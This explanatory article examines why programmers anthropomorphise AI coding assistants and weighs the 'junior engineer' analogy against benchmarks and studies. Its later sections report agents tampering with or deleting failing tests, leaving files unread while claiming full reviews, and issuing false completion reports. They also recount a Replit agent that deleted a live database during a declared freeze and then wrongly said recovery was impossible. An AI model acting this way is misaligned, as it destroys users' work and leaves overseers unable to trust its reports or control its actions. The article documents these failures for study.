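# Anthropomorphism of AI coding assistants and how it shapes programmers' expectations

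## What is an AI coding assistant, and what does it mean to anthropomorphise one?

An AI coding assistant is a software product that writes, edits or explains code in response to ordinary language or to the code around a programmer's cursor. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, as well as general chatbots such as ChatGPT, since people can ask them for code. Programmers direct these products in the same language they use with one another, and many also talk about them as they would about colleagues, saying that the assistant misunderstood, forgot or got lazy. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as intentions, memory, diligence or feelings to something that is not human. It matters in programming because it shapes what people expect of the assistant. Someone who thinks an assistant has "learned" a rule will stop repeating it, and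 whether that is wise depends on how the product works.

### From prompt to code

Every current coding assistant contains a large language model, a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model then calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a function. If the prompt is the opening line of a Python function named `average`, the model will probably continue with code that divides a sum by a count, because such code tends to follow similar lines in its training data. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different code each time.

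The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training, first to improve the model's text prediction and later to make it follow instructions and solve programming tasks. When training ends, the developer fixes the weights and releases the result as a model version, and ordinary use does not change them. Anything else that influences the output has to be in the context, which is all the text the model receives for a given calculation: the latest prompt, the earlier conversation, and any files the surrounding software has added. The maximum length of the context is called the context window.

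### From completing lines to editing projects

Lau and Guo (2025), in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, compared 90 systems and divided their history into an autocomplete period (2021–2022), a chat period (2023–2024) and a shift towards agents (2024–2025). The earliest product they found, Tabnine, used OpenAI's GPT-2 model in 2019 to complete fragments of code. GitHub Copilot brought code completion to a mass audience in 2021 and had more than a million paying users within two years. An autocomplete tool proposes the next few lines while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. The tool doesn't hold a conversation, so there is little that a programmer could mistake for a person.

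ChatGPT added dialogue in late 2022. A programmer could now describe a bug, paste in the error message and argue with the reply, but still had to copy the code from a browser into the project by hand. Coding agents, which are assistants that act over many steps with little supervision, removed the need for copying. Given a complaint that customers cannot reset their passwords, an agent searches the project, edits the relevant files, runs the tests, edits again when a test fails, and then summarises the changes. To the programmer, this looks much like handing a ticket to a colleague. By August 2025, Lau and Guo were noting products that run many copies of an agent in parallel, which they also compared to people, calling them a "fleet" of software engineers.

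### The model and the harness

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Other software, called the harness, acts on that text and supplies the model with instructions, tools, files and memory. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and treated an agent as a model plus a harness.

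The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. If the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, say to search the project for the word "password", the harness runs the search, perhaps after asking the programmer for permission, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. This loop ends when the output contains no request or when the agent reaches a limit on steps or cost. When an agent seems to recall a file it opened ten minutes earlier, it is usually because the file's text is still in the context. A long session can outgrow the context window, and the harness then has to drop or condense older material, which is one way an agent can "forget" an earlier instruction.

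Harnesses differ enormously in size. The smallest that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, a command line; Claude Code has 43 tools. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different models and dates, but a capable model evidently needs only a small harness to fix a bug. Other evidence suggests that the harness matters. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a program automatically revised a harness that started with only a command line, and the revised agent reached 71.9% on the same benchmark. The improvement came from new tools, intermediate software and long-term memory, not from rewording the standing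 instructions alone.

The programmer doesn't see this division. They see one product with one name, and they credit or blame "the AI" for the result. When an agent edits the wrong copy of a settings file, the cause may be a weak model, or it may be a search tool that returned only the first match. An agent that seems to have got worse overnight may have the same weights as before and a different harness. Harnesses change quickly. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight systems with their versions from one quarter earlier and found that vendors were copying each other's conventions and moving rules of behaviour out of the prompt text and into configuration settings.

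### What carries over to the next session

Suppose a project uses pnpm, a program for installing JavaScript packages, but a coding agent keeps running npm, a better-known alternative. The programmer types "we use pnpm here", and the agent runs pnpm for the rest of the session because that sentence is now part of its context. The model's weights have not changed. According to Anthropic's documentation, every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, so when the programmer starts a new session the next morning, the correction is gone unless it was saved to a file.

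One place for it is an instruction file, a text file of standing rules that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. The most widespread format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its home page. The sample file there lists the commands for installing packages and running tests, along with preferences such as single quotes and no semicolons. Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the format has no mandatory sections and that people write it in ordinary Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, its agent Codex assembles these instructions once per run, so a rule that someone adds mid-session will normally take effect only at the next launch.

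Corrections can also persist in saved notes. Claude Code can write notes for itself from the user's corrections, and OpenAI's *Customization* describes similar "memories" for Codex. The harness puts these notes into the context of later sessions, so the agent may well run pnpm the next morning even if nobody has edited a file. To the programmer, this looks just like learning. But an instruction file is shared with everyone who works on the project, whereas Codex's memories carry local context, so a colleague who opens the same project may have to repeat the correction.

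A written rule makes the right output more likely, but it does not guarantee that the agent will follow the rule. Anthropic warns that Claude treats both instruction files and notes as context, "not enforced configuration". For an action that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a check that the harness runs before it carries out a request. The hook can block the action whatever the model has produced. A vendor may also use conversations to train a later model version, where its terms allow, but that version has its own weights, and users cannot count on any particular correction carrying over to it.

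### Politeness, prediction and belief

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. It need not be humanlike. Most people don't think of a thermostat as having a personality, though many still misunderstand how it works. Mental models of AI vary unusually widely. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed AI professionals and analysed millions of news articles and social media posts, and found that ideas of AI ranged from a conventional software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion. Programmers often think of AI as a junior engineer, an inexperienced colleague whose work needs review.

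People use the word "anthropomorphism" for at least three kinds of behaviour here, and they come apart easily.

Polite wording is the most visible sign of anthropomorphism and the least informative. Gibbons's *The 4 Degrees of Anthropomorphism of Generative AI* describes a usability study of ChatGPT in which one participant wished the chatbot good morning and said goodbye at the end. When asked why, he couldn't give a reason. A programmer who types "please fix the failing test" is probably also writing "please" out of habit.

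Predicting by analogy with people goes further. A programmer may add detail to a request because a vague one would confuse a new colleague, and so would probably produce poor work from the agent too. This prediction is about behaviour, and it can be right whether or not anything in the machine resembles confusion. Another participant in the study that Gibbons describes praised ChatGPT's answers because "you will remember" the tone she liked. She was half right. The praise stays in the context and can influence later answers in the same conversation, but a new conversation starts without it unless the product has saved a note. People disagree about whether such analogies are a sound method.

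Programmers may also believe that the tool has a mind, for example that it understands what the project is for or dislikes being scolded. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish agency, which covers capacities such as planning and self-control, from experience, which covers pain, pleasure and consciousness. They point out that someone can attribute one to a system without attributing the other. A programmer can be convinced that an agent plans its work and still feel no guilt about closing it halfway through a task.

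Evidence about one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, thanking the tool often in chat does not establish that a programmer expects human judgement from it, and programmers who never do so may still assume that the agent would have mentioned any failed tests.

### Why people do it

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the standard psychological account of why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more than others. It proposes three causes: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit, how much a person wants to explain and predict the thing's behaviour, and how much the person wants company.

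Most of us know more about people than about anything else that acts, so we use that knowledge by default to understand unfamiliar things, and more readily when they resemble humans. In older research, the resemblance was often in faces or movement. With language models it is in the language, which until recently only people could produce at length and to the point. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a mind that fluent text gives whether or not the evidence supports one. For example, a coding agent might end its work with "I've fixed the login bug and checked that nothing else broke." From a colleague, that sentence would imply that they had tried the login page and had a reputation at stake. The programmer assumes the same of the agent, which may only have run an incomplete test suite once. On this theory,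 the tendency to anthropomorphise should weaken as people learn how the assistant works, because they can then reason from that instead of from what they know about people.

The wish to predict has the best direct evidence. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) asked 49 students how often their computers malfunctioned and how far the machines seemed to have minds of their own. The two were positively correlated (0.52). In a second group of 63, who rated whether their computers behaved as if they had beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34. People with troublesome computers might differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they described 30 gadgets to 32 people, presenting each gadget as predictable to some and unpredictable to others. One was an alarm clock that either ran away or jumped on top of its owner when they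 pressed snooze. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets as more humanlike, at 2.02 against 1.69 on a seven-point scale. The effect is reliable but small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so few participants sincerely credited the gadgets with free will.

Coding agents often behave in ways that trigger this motive. An agent might fix a bug neatly on Monday, then delete the failing test on Tuesday when given nearly the same prompt. A programmer may make sense of this by giving the agent a motive, such as "It was trying to get out of the work." In their last experiment, Waytz and colleagues found that anthropomorphising a thing made it *appear* more predictable and understandable. A programmer can feel that they understand an agent without being any better at predicting what it will do next.

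The wish for company is harder to identify in programming. Lonely people are more inclined to see humanlike qualities in pets and gadgets, and Waytz and colleagues report that experimentally induced loneliness also leads people to describe their pets as more human. The nearest programming case is talking a problem through. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a study of experienced developers, describes one who used an agent as a "rubber ducky", after the practice of explaining a bug aloud to a toy duck until the mistake becomes obvious. Developers in the study enjoyed working with agents as a kind of collaboration, though many preferred to do the thinking and lead the conversation themselves. These findings fit a liking for clear thinking about as well as a liking for company.

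### People being polite to computers

Older research holds that people treat computers socially without believing anything in particular about them. Nass and colleagues called this idea "computers are social actors", meaning that the social rules between people also apply between people and machines. In the best-known experiment, from 1994, participants studied 20 facts with a tutoring program and took a test, after which the program praised its own teaching. They then rated the program, some on the same computer and some on an identical one in another room. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them directly than when a third party asks. Participants did the same with the program, rating it 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, although it never called itself "I". If the finding carries over, a rating request in the window where a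 coding agent has just finished a task will get better marks than a separate survey about the same work.

This finding may not carry over. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the conditions (5.7 in both). The original had only ten people per condition, so chance may have played a large part. Heyselaar favours a different explanation, that computers with any social behaviour were novel in the early 1990s and are now ordinary. But Heyselaar also concedes that people today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite in both conditions.

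Neither experiment involved a machine that holds a conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of how people talk to chatbots, predicts that the social effect will apply to language models, which are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. This is only a prediction so far. If novelty does cause the effect, it should fade as people get used to the models, and programmers who spend all day with a coding agent should be among the first to stop being polite to it.

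## Why do programmers describe these tools as junior engineers?

Programmers compare a coding assistant to a junior engineer who can write working code but doesn't yet know the project. Some say "intern" or "new hire" instead. The comparison appears in conference talks, researchers' interviews with engineers, and manuals from the companies that sell the assistants.

It is harder to say how many programmers make this comparison. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG in which 76% of executives viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. But few executives review code, and viewing AI as a coworker doesn't necessarily mean viewing it as a junior one. There is better evidence on which programmers make the comparison.

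### Who sees a junior colleague

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, runs a large survey of developers. Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025), in *From Teacher to Colleague*, analysed part of the 2024 edition, which ran in May and June. They kept 19,820 respondents whose work included programming. Of these, 8,073 answered questions about their experience with AI, and 3,380 answered the question "In which roles do you see AI tools for developers". The survey offered 13 roles, including tool, reference guide, teacher, junior colleague, senior colleague and companion, and respondents could write in their own or choose "None of the above".

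The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each answer to estimate how the odds of choosing it change with coding experience. An odds ratio above 1 means that more experienced developers chose the answer more often, and a ratio below 1 means they chose it less often.

| Answer | Odds ratio per unit of experience | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 1.38 | 1.18–1.61 |
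| Junior colleague | 1.17 | 1.05–1.30 |
| Content generator | 1.09 | 1.03–1.15 |
| Tool | 0.99 | 0.96–1.03 |
| Teacher | 0.88 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Senior colleague | 0.88 | 0.76–1.01 |

Only four associations remained significant after a correction for testing so many answers at once. More experienced developers were more likely to see the tool as a junior colleague or a content generator, or to see it as having no role, while less experienced developers were more likely to see it as a teacher. "Senior colleague" also became less popular with experience, about as steeply as "teacher", but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

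It's difficult to tell how large these effects are. The ratios are per "unit" of experience, which the paper doesn't define. The unit is probably not a single year, because ten extra years would then multiply the odds of "None of the above" by about 25. Zakharov and colleagues also don't report what share of developers chose each role. Their analysis shows who is more likely to see the assistant as a junior colleague, but this could be a minority view even among the most experienced developers.

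Experience was almost uncorrelated with the number of AI tools people had tried (−0.005), so veterans' views don't seem to come from having tried fewer products. Zakharov and colleagues suggest that novices want instruction, while experienced developers may want a collaborator, even if it isn't fully reliable. A simpler explanation is that people compare the assistant's ability with their own. The same answer about database indexes can teach a student something but strike a veteran as a decent first draft with a mistake in it. Veterans are also more likely to have supervised a junior engineer, so that human comparison comes to mind most readily, as the theory in *On seeing human* would predict. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that experience makes people anthropomorphise more, since a content generator isn't a person and the steepest rise was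 in "None of the above".

### What in the products invites the comparison

Coding agents were still new in mid-2024, and most survey respondents probably knew AI as autocomplete or a chatbot. Some still saw it as a junior colleague, so conversation in ordinary language may be enough to give that impression, even without the further cues that later products added.

A programmer can now give an agent the same written task as a colleague. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, these tasks are written as "issues", each describing a bug or a piece of work. GitHub's *Onboarding your AI peer programmer* includes a sample issue about moving a project's tests from one testing library to another. The issue lists the requirements, the location of the existing tests and a recommended order of work. GitHub presents it as a good issue for both human developers and Copilot, and nothing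 in its text indicates which of them will do the work.

Coding assistants reply in the first person. In a sample exchange in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the assistant writes, "I'll inspect the logs and then summarize root cause and remediation." Assistants also tend to apologise when a programmer points out a mistake. A colleague's apology suggests that they'll try not to repeat the mistake, but an assistant that apologises may still repeat it in the next session.

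Many products also display "thinking". A reasoning model generates intermediate text before its answer, and OpenAI keeps that text hidden but lets developers request a summary. In OpenAI's sample, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary, also in the first person, describes wanting to keep the answer brief and considering adding a hint of Paris's charm. The final answer is one plain sentence. A reader could easily picture someone hesitating over their tone, although the summary is separate from the reasoning itself.

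Product names are another reason. "Copilot" is a job title, and Claude and Devin are human first names. Cognition, which makes Devin, writes of "a fleet of Devins".

Another reason is that the work arrives in the same form as a colleague's. Programmers on a team normally submit a change as a pull request, a page that shows the lines to be added or removed and lets colleagues comment before the change is merged into the main code. GitHub invites users to assign an issue to Copilot "just like you would a teammate", and lists Copilot among the people they can choose. According to GitHub's *Using the Copilot Coding Agent*, the agent usually takes 5 to 30 minutes and then opens a pull request. If a reviewer comments, for example, that a login limit should use a different time window, the agent revises the code and adds the new version to the same page, but it can't merge or deploy anything itself.

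Unlike the other cues, this last one doesn't depend on how the tool is presented. Even a programmer who regards Copilot as only software has to read its pull request, comment on it and decide whether to accept it. A senior engineer does the same with a junior's work, so the comparison is accurate about who approves what.

### How vendors teach it

Programmers can get the comparison from the vendors, who recommend it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to treat Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who hasn't yet learned how the team does things. The guide covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic has kept the advice as its models have become more capable.

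OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes a reasoning model as "like a senior co-worker", to whom a developer can give a goal and leave the details. It describes a GPT model, which in that guide means a faster, cheaper model that needs more explicit instructions, as "like a junior coworker". OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends treating its coding agent, Codex, as "a teammate you configure and improve over time", which oddly mixes the language of colleagues and software. GitHub is more direct and calls Copilot's agent "a junior developer who never sleeps".

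Cognition has taken the idea furthest. It launched its agent in a post titled *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, and wrote there that it was building "AI teammates". Eighteen months later it published *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025). The company tried to grade Devin on the kind of competency chart that employers use for engineers, but found this difficult because a human engineer's skills tend to cluster around one level and Devin's did not. It rated Devin as senior at understanding large codebases and junior at execution. Devin did best on tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Cognition also reported that people were merging 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% the year before. The review ends with an invitation for anyone "interested in hiring Devin" to talk to the sales team.

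The companies mean different things by the comparison. Anthropic describes a brilliant new employee who only lacks information, OpenAI describes a junior coworker who needs someone to spell out the steps, and Cognition describes a junior engineer who can't take an ambiguous project from start to finish using their own judgement. The difference affects what a programmer should do when something goes wrong. If an agent puts a new file in the wrong folder because nobody explained the project's layout, a sentence in the instruction file will probably fix the problem. If the agent has that information and still picks a design that will be hard to maintain, more information may not help much, and the programmer might do better to choose the design themselves.

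There is probably also a commercial motive. Buyers tend to compare the price of software with that of other software, but they compare the price of a tool sold as an employee with a salary, which is far higher. Cognition's review encourages the comparison with employees by setting Devin's times beside human ones, such as 1.5 minutes to fix a security vulnerability against an average of 30 minutes for a developer at one customer. The word "junior" also lowers expectations, because people expect a junior engineer to make mistakes. When a mistake reaches customers, they tend to ask why the reviewer missed it.

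The advice may still be good, but vendors' enthusiasm for it is weak evidence that it works. Calling an AI tool an employee may even do harm, since Ferrazzi and Smith report an experiment in which people caught fewer errors in work they believed came from an "AI employee".

### The practical case for it

The better arguments come from programmers who have used the comparison in their own work. In Zed's *Agentic Engineering in Action* (2025), Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, explains how he directed an agent that helped write a change to Ghostty, the terminal program he develops. He coaches junior engineers by giving them "a well-scoped problem with a lot of guardrails", and he gave the agent the same instructions he would have given a junior who was new to the project. He said that open-ended problems had been "a disaster" for his juniors and that AI was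 "sort of in that state right now".

Hashimoto remained the architect. He decided how to structure the code, how data would move through the program and where the program would store its state, and then asked the agent to reach the goal within that design. He thought that if he had only reported the bug and asked for a fix, the agent would probably have written one that nobody could maintain. Once the bug was gone, he gave the agent some easy tidying. While it worked, he stress-tested the fix and found another bug.

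Hashimoto's method is essentially to specify the task, supply context and review the result. Programmers already do these things for new colleagues, and the argument for comparing an agent to a junior engineer is that it reminds them to do the same for the agent.

GitHub warns that "Add input validation" is too vague, and suggests instead asking the agent to check the email format and require passwords of at least eight characters on the registration page. An experienced engineer would rarely give a new hire the vague version, but might well type it into a chat box, which looks more like a search engine than a colleague. The comparison with a junior engineer also applies to the size of the task. Lenny Distilled's *Teach AI like junior engineers, not magic tools* quotes advice to start Devin on the easier tickets, find out what it needs to test its own code, and only then give it more.

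Anthropic proposes testing a prompt by showing it to a colleague who knows little about the task and asking them to follow it. If the prompt would confuse the colleague, it will confuse Claude too. Anthropic also recommends giving reasons, as one would to a person. Its example is a rule against ellipses, which works better with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. Given the reason, the model is more likely to avoid other symbols that can't be read aloud, which the rule alone doesn't cover. Both techniques rest on predictions made by analogy with people, which anyone can check against the model's output.

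*Why Senior Java Developers Are Using AI Coding Tools Wrong* (Eisele, 2026) is mainly about review. It reports on a conference talk by Aleksander Stensby, whose first tip is to treat the AI like a junior intern. When a junior developer submits messy code, a good manager explains what is wrong and shows them good code instead of firing them. Many people, however, accept whatever the AI produces and then complain about "AI slop". In Stensby's view, bad output is often a problem with the programmer's way of working, not with the model. He also wants programmers to put each correction into a rule file so that the mistake doesn't return. The comparison is weakest here, because a human junior remembers corrections without a file, and a programmer on the blog avdi.codes objects that an agent "will never learn from that experience".

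"Junior" also has an advantage over other human labels, because it is more likely to lead to too much checking than too little. According to Ferrazzi and Smith, who advise companies on management, people who mistakenly see an agent as an expert may fail to question it, those who see a teammate may assume that it knows what the organisation knows, and those who see an intern may waste time micromanaging work that it can already do reliably. Wasting time is usually the least harmful of these mistakes in software, where an unquestioned error can reach customers. But the waste grows as agents improve, and a team that checks every line of routine work from a reliable agent loses much of the benefit of having one.

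These accounts all come from people who found that the approach worked for them. None of them compared programmers who think of the agent as a junior engineer with programmers who follow the same three habits but think of it as a tool. There is some reason to doubt that the analogy is necessary. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) describes learning to use agents by doing his work twice, first by hand and then by getting an agent to match the result without seeing his solution. He found the process excruciating, but came away with rules much like his earlier advice: break the work into clear, separate tasks, plan vague requests before starting on them, and give the agent a way to check its own work. He arrived at these by trial and error, and the essay doesn't present the agent as a junior engineer, though it does call it a "robot friend". OpenAI's template for a Codex prompt likewise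 asks for a goal, context, constraints and a definition of done, which are useful whether or not the programmer thinks of the agent as a junior engineer.

If the comparison is mainly a reminder of how to work with juniors, it should be most useful to people who have done so. An engineer who has spent ten years reviewing other people's code knows what to look for in a junior's pull request, but a student who has never supervised anyone gets much less from being told to treat the agent as a junior. In the JetBrains survey, less experienced developers were more likely to see the tool as a teacher.

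## Where does the comparison with a junior engineer fail?

Calling a coding agent a junior engineer implies that somebody should review its work. It also suggests that the agent will learn from corrections, be weak where novices are weak, ask when it is unsure, be able to explain what it did, and bear some responsibility for its mistakes. These are separate predictions, and some fail much worse than others.

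### Does it learn from a correction?

Suppose a company's code has two login modules. Both work, but the team has decided to retire the older one. In week one, a new hire and a coding agent each build a page with the old module. A reviewer tells each to use the new one, and both fix their pages the same day.

In week four, the reviewer asks each of them for a password-reset page. The new hire uses the new module without a reminder. She may also have asked why the team is retiring the old one, learned that it handles expired sessions badly, and begun to notice the same flaw elsewhere.

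An agent without saved notes can rely only on the code. It finds two working modules and no sign of which one the team prefers. It may well pick the old one, especially if most existing pages use it. If it does, the reviewer has to repeat the correction.

With a saved note, the agent will probably use the new module, but it has only the note's wording to go on. If the note says to use the new module "for pages", the agent may still use the old one in a background script, where a person would see that the same reason applies. If the team changes its mind in week three, the new hire will probably hear about it over lunch, but the note stays wrong until somebody edits it.

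*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment. The researchers built a small project with two interchangeable login modules and did not record in the code which one the team had chosen. Agents starting a fresh session without memory called the choice "a genuine tie", guessed, and picked the wrong module every time. When an earlier session had saved the decision, they never picked the wrong one. A frontier model and a smaller one gave identical results, since even a more capable model can't work out a decision that exists only in people's heads. The test was very small, however, and the rule was very simple.

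Real corrections are harder to carry over. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 cases from one programmer's sessions in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, covering, for example, cleaning up files and following the programmer's style. They then tested six models on the tasks with different kinds of help.

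| What the agent had | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Written rules helped a lot, but agents still broke nearly half of them. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. The tasks come from one person's recurring complaints, which are probably harder to fix than most. Nobody has given new hires the same test, so it isn't clear how much better a person would do.

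Cockayne (2026), in *You can't go for a beer with it*, considers the objection that a model starts every session with no information about its user, and asks how that is so different from a junior engineer. Cockayne has mentored engineers for years, often has to teach them the same thing again a month later, and writes down whatever they forget. This is a fair reply, because for facts and conventions a good note does much of what a colleague's memory would do. As *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out, people can also inspect a saved memory and reverse it, which they can't do with a colleague's bad habit. A team can also copy a note to all its agents at once.

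Not every agent has this kind of memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, found five that keep knowledge between sessions and five that don't. Several of the five that don't still load instructions that users write.

Notes seem much worse at passing on experience. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), researchers gave agents 111 coding tasks, each with a lesson from earlier work on the same project. They had already confirmed that each lesson helped one reference model. The lessons raised the success rates of four of five other models by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, which is too little to rule out chance. When four existing memory systems had to find useful lessons themselves, 11 of the 12 pairings of system and model did no better than the model with no memory. A junior engineer who has spent a month fixing bugs in a project is usually noticeably better at fixing the next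 one.

In *Stop Treating AI Tools Like Junior Developers*, McCue sums up the difference as "briefing, not training". A junior who is taught to spot a slow database query will catch it without help next month, and the reviewer can check less. An hour spent explaining the same thing to an agent is mostly wasted unless someone turns the explanation into a rule or an automatic check. Agents do improve, but often for reasons unrelated to the user's efforts. Cockayne wrote a style guide in August to stop agents from producing walls of text, and found in September that a newer model gave clearer answers without it.

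### Is it weak where novices are weak?

The word "junior" understates what agents can now do. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000 and included at least eight milestones, so most would have taken a skilled freelancer well over a day. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then built the software with no further help. It got credit only if the result passed every test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 67 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63, and the weakest of the nine models on 39.

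These tasks are somewhat easier than the original jobs because the researchers supplied starter projects, replaced the clients' accounts with local substitutes, and left out design work that is hard to grade. Still, few junior engineers could complete two-thirds of them alone.

Agents also have expert knowledge that juniors lack. Avdi Grimm, in *Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies*, describes telling an agent to use the "Table Data Gateway" pattern, in which one object handles all access to a database table. The agent did it perfectly the first time. Grimm thinks a junior would have needed much more hand-holding.

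Yet the same agents make mistakes that a novice probably wouldn't. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports on review tasks in which agents had to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Most of these incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model) ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A junior engineer might skim a file, but few would leave one unopened and then tell their manager they had read everything. Grimm also complains that when an agent can't work out why a test is failing, it will eventually tamper with the test, even after being told not to.

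Calling an agent a "junior" can therefore make programmers expect too much of it or too little. McCue argues that the label used to overstate what the tools could do and now leads teams to waste them on the wrong work. A programmer can run five agents in parallel on one well-specified task each, though nobody would hand a junior engineer five tasks at once. Programmers may also skip checks that would insult a person, such as checking whether the agent opened the files it was reviewing.

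Some defenders adjust the comparison instead. The creator of the database RavenDB, in *15+ years of working with coding agents*, describes Claude as a junior developer "who is also a savant", with gaps in its knowledge that "will surprise you". He recommends reviewing its work as he learned to review his growing team's, without expecting perfection. This is sensible management advice, but if the gaps come as a surprise, calling Claude a junior doesn't help anyone predict where they will be.

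### Does it ask when it is unsure?

A good engineer who gets a vague specification works out what they can and asks about the rest. Juniors do this less reliably, and some are too embarrassed to ask, but they usually know when they are stuck.

In the spring of 2026, agents were much worse at this. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted several details in each. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without saying how short a quick stop is. The agents had a tool for asking a knowledgeable colleague, played by a second model. With all the details supplied, the four models tested solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing details, they solved 1% to 9%. They tended to make an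 assumption and carry on.

Agents can now ask good questions, and newer models are far better at it than earlier ones. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77, while the four models from the original paper scored between 4 and 38.

It is less certain whether agents ask in everyday use, because the benchmark's instructions tell the agent that someone is available and that it should ask. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial products in May. Codex solved 7% of them with its standard settings and 53% after the researchers added forceful instructions, including a warning that it would fail if it did not ask. Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15% with the best changes they found. Both products were running older models. An agent's willingness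 to ask can depend on a sentence in the harness that the programmer has never read, while a junior's depends on their confidence and on how colleagues respond to questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results from real use. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the classifications came from Claude itself.

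A programmer who expects an agent to act like a person will assume a request was clear if the agent asks no questions, which can be a serious mistake. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models they tested, completed 6% of the freelance jobs from the initial request alone, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. It is better to write down the details, or at least to tell the agent to ask questions before it starts. The answers also have to be good, because in Chen, Zhong and colleagues' *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), conversations with simulated users who gave vague answers were long and produced little.

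### Can it say what it did, and why?

A colleague who says a job is done is normally describing something they remember doing. An agent's report is more text generated by the model, and although the record of its actions may be in the context, nothing forces the report to match that record.

*AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program gave the required output in both test cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 that reported failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's report of failure deserves more trust than its report of success.

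*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it identified overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update therefore hadn't changed, but a reviewer who read only the code would have found nothing wrong.

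Admissions of failure can also be false, as a widely reported accident showed in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out an agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked, run commands without permission and "destroyed months of work in seconds".

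When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, he wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces, the agent called a rollback impossible and said that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried it anyway, and "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described the feature as covering database changes. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still repeats the false account, recording "permanent data loss".

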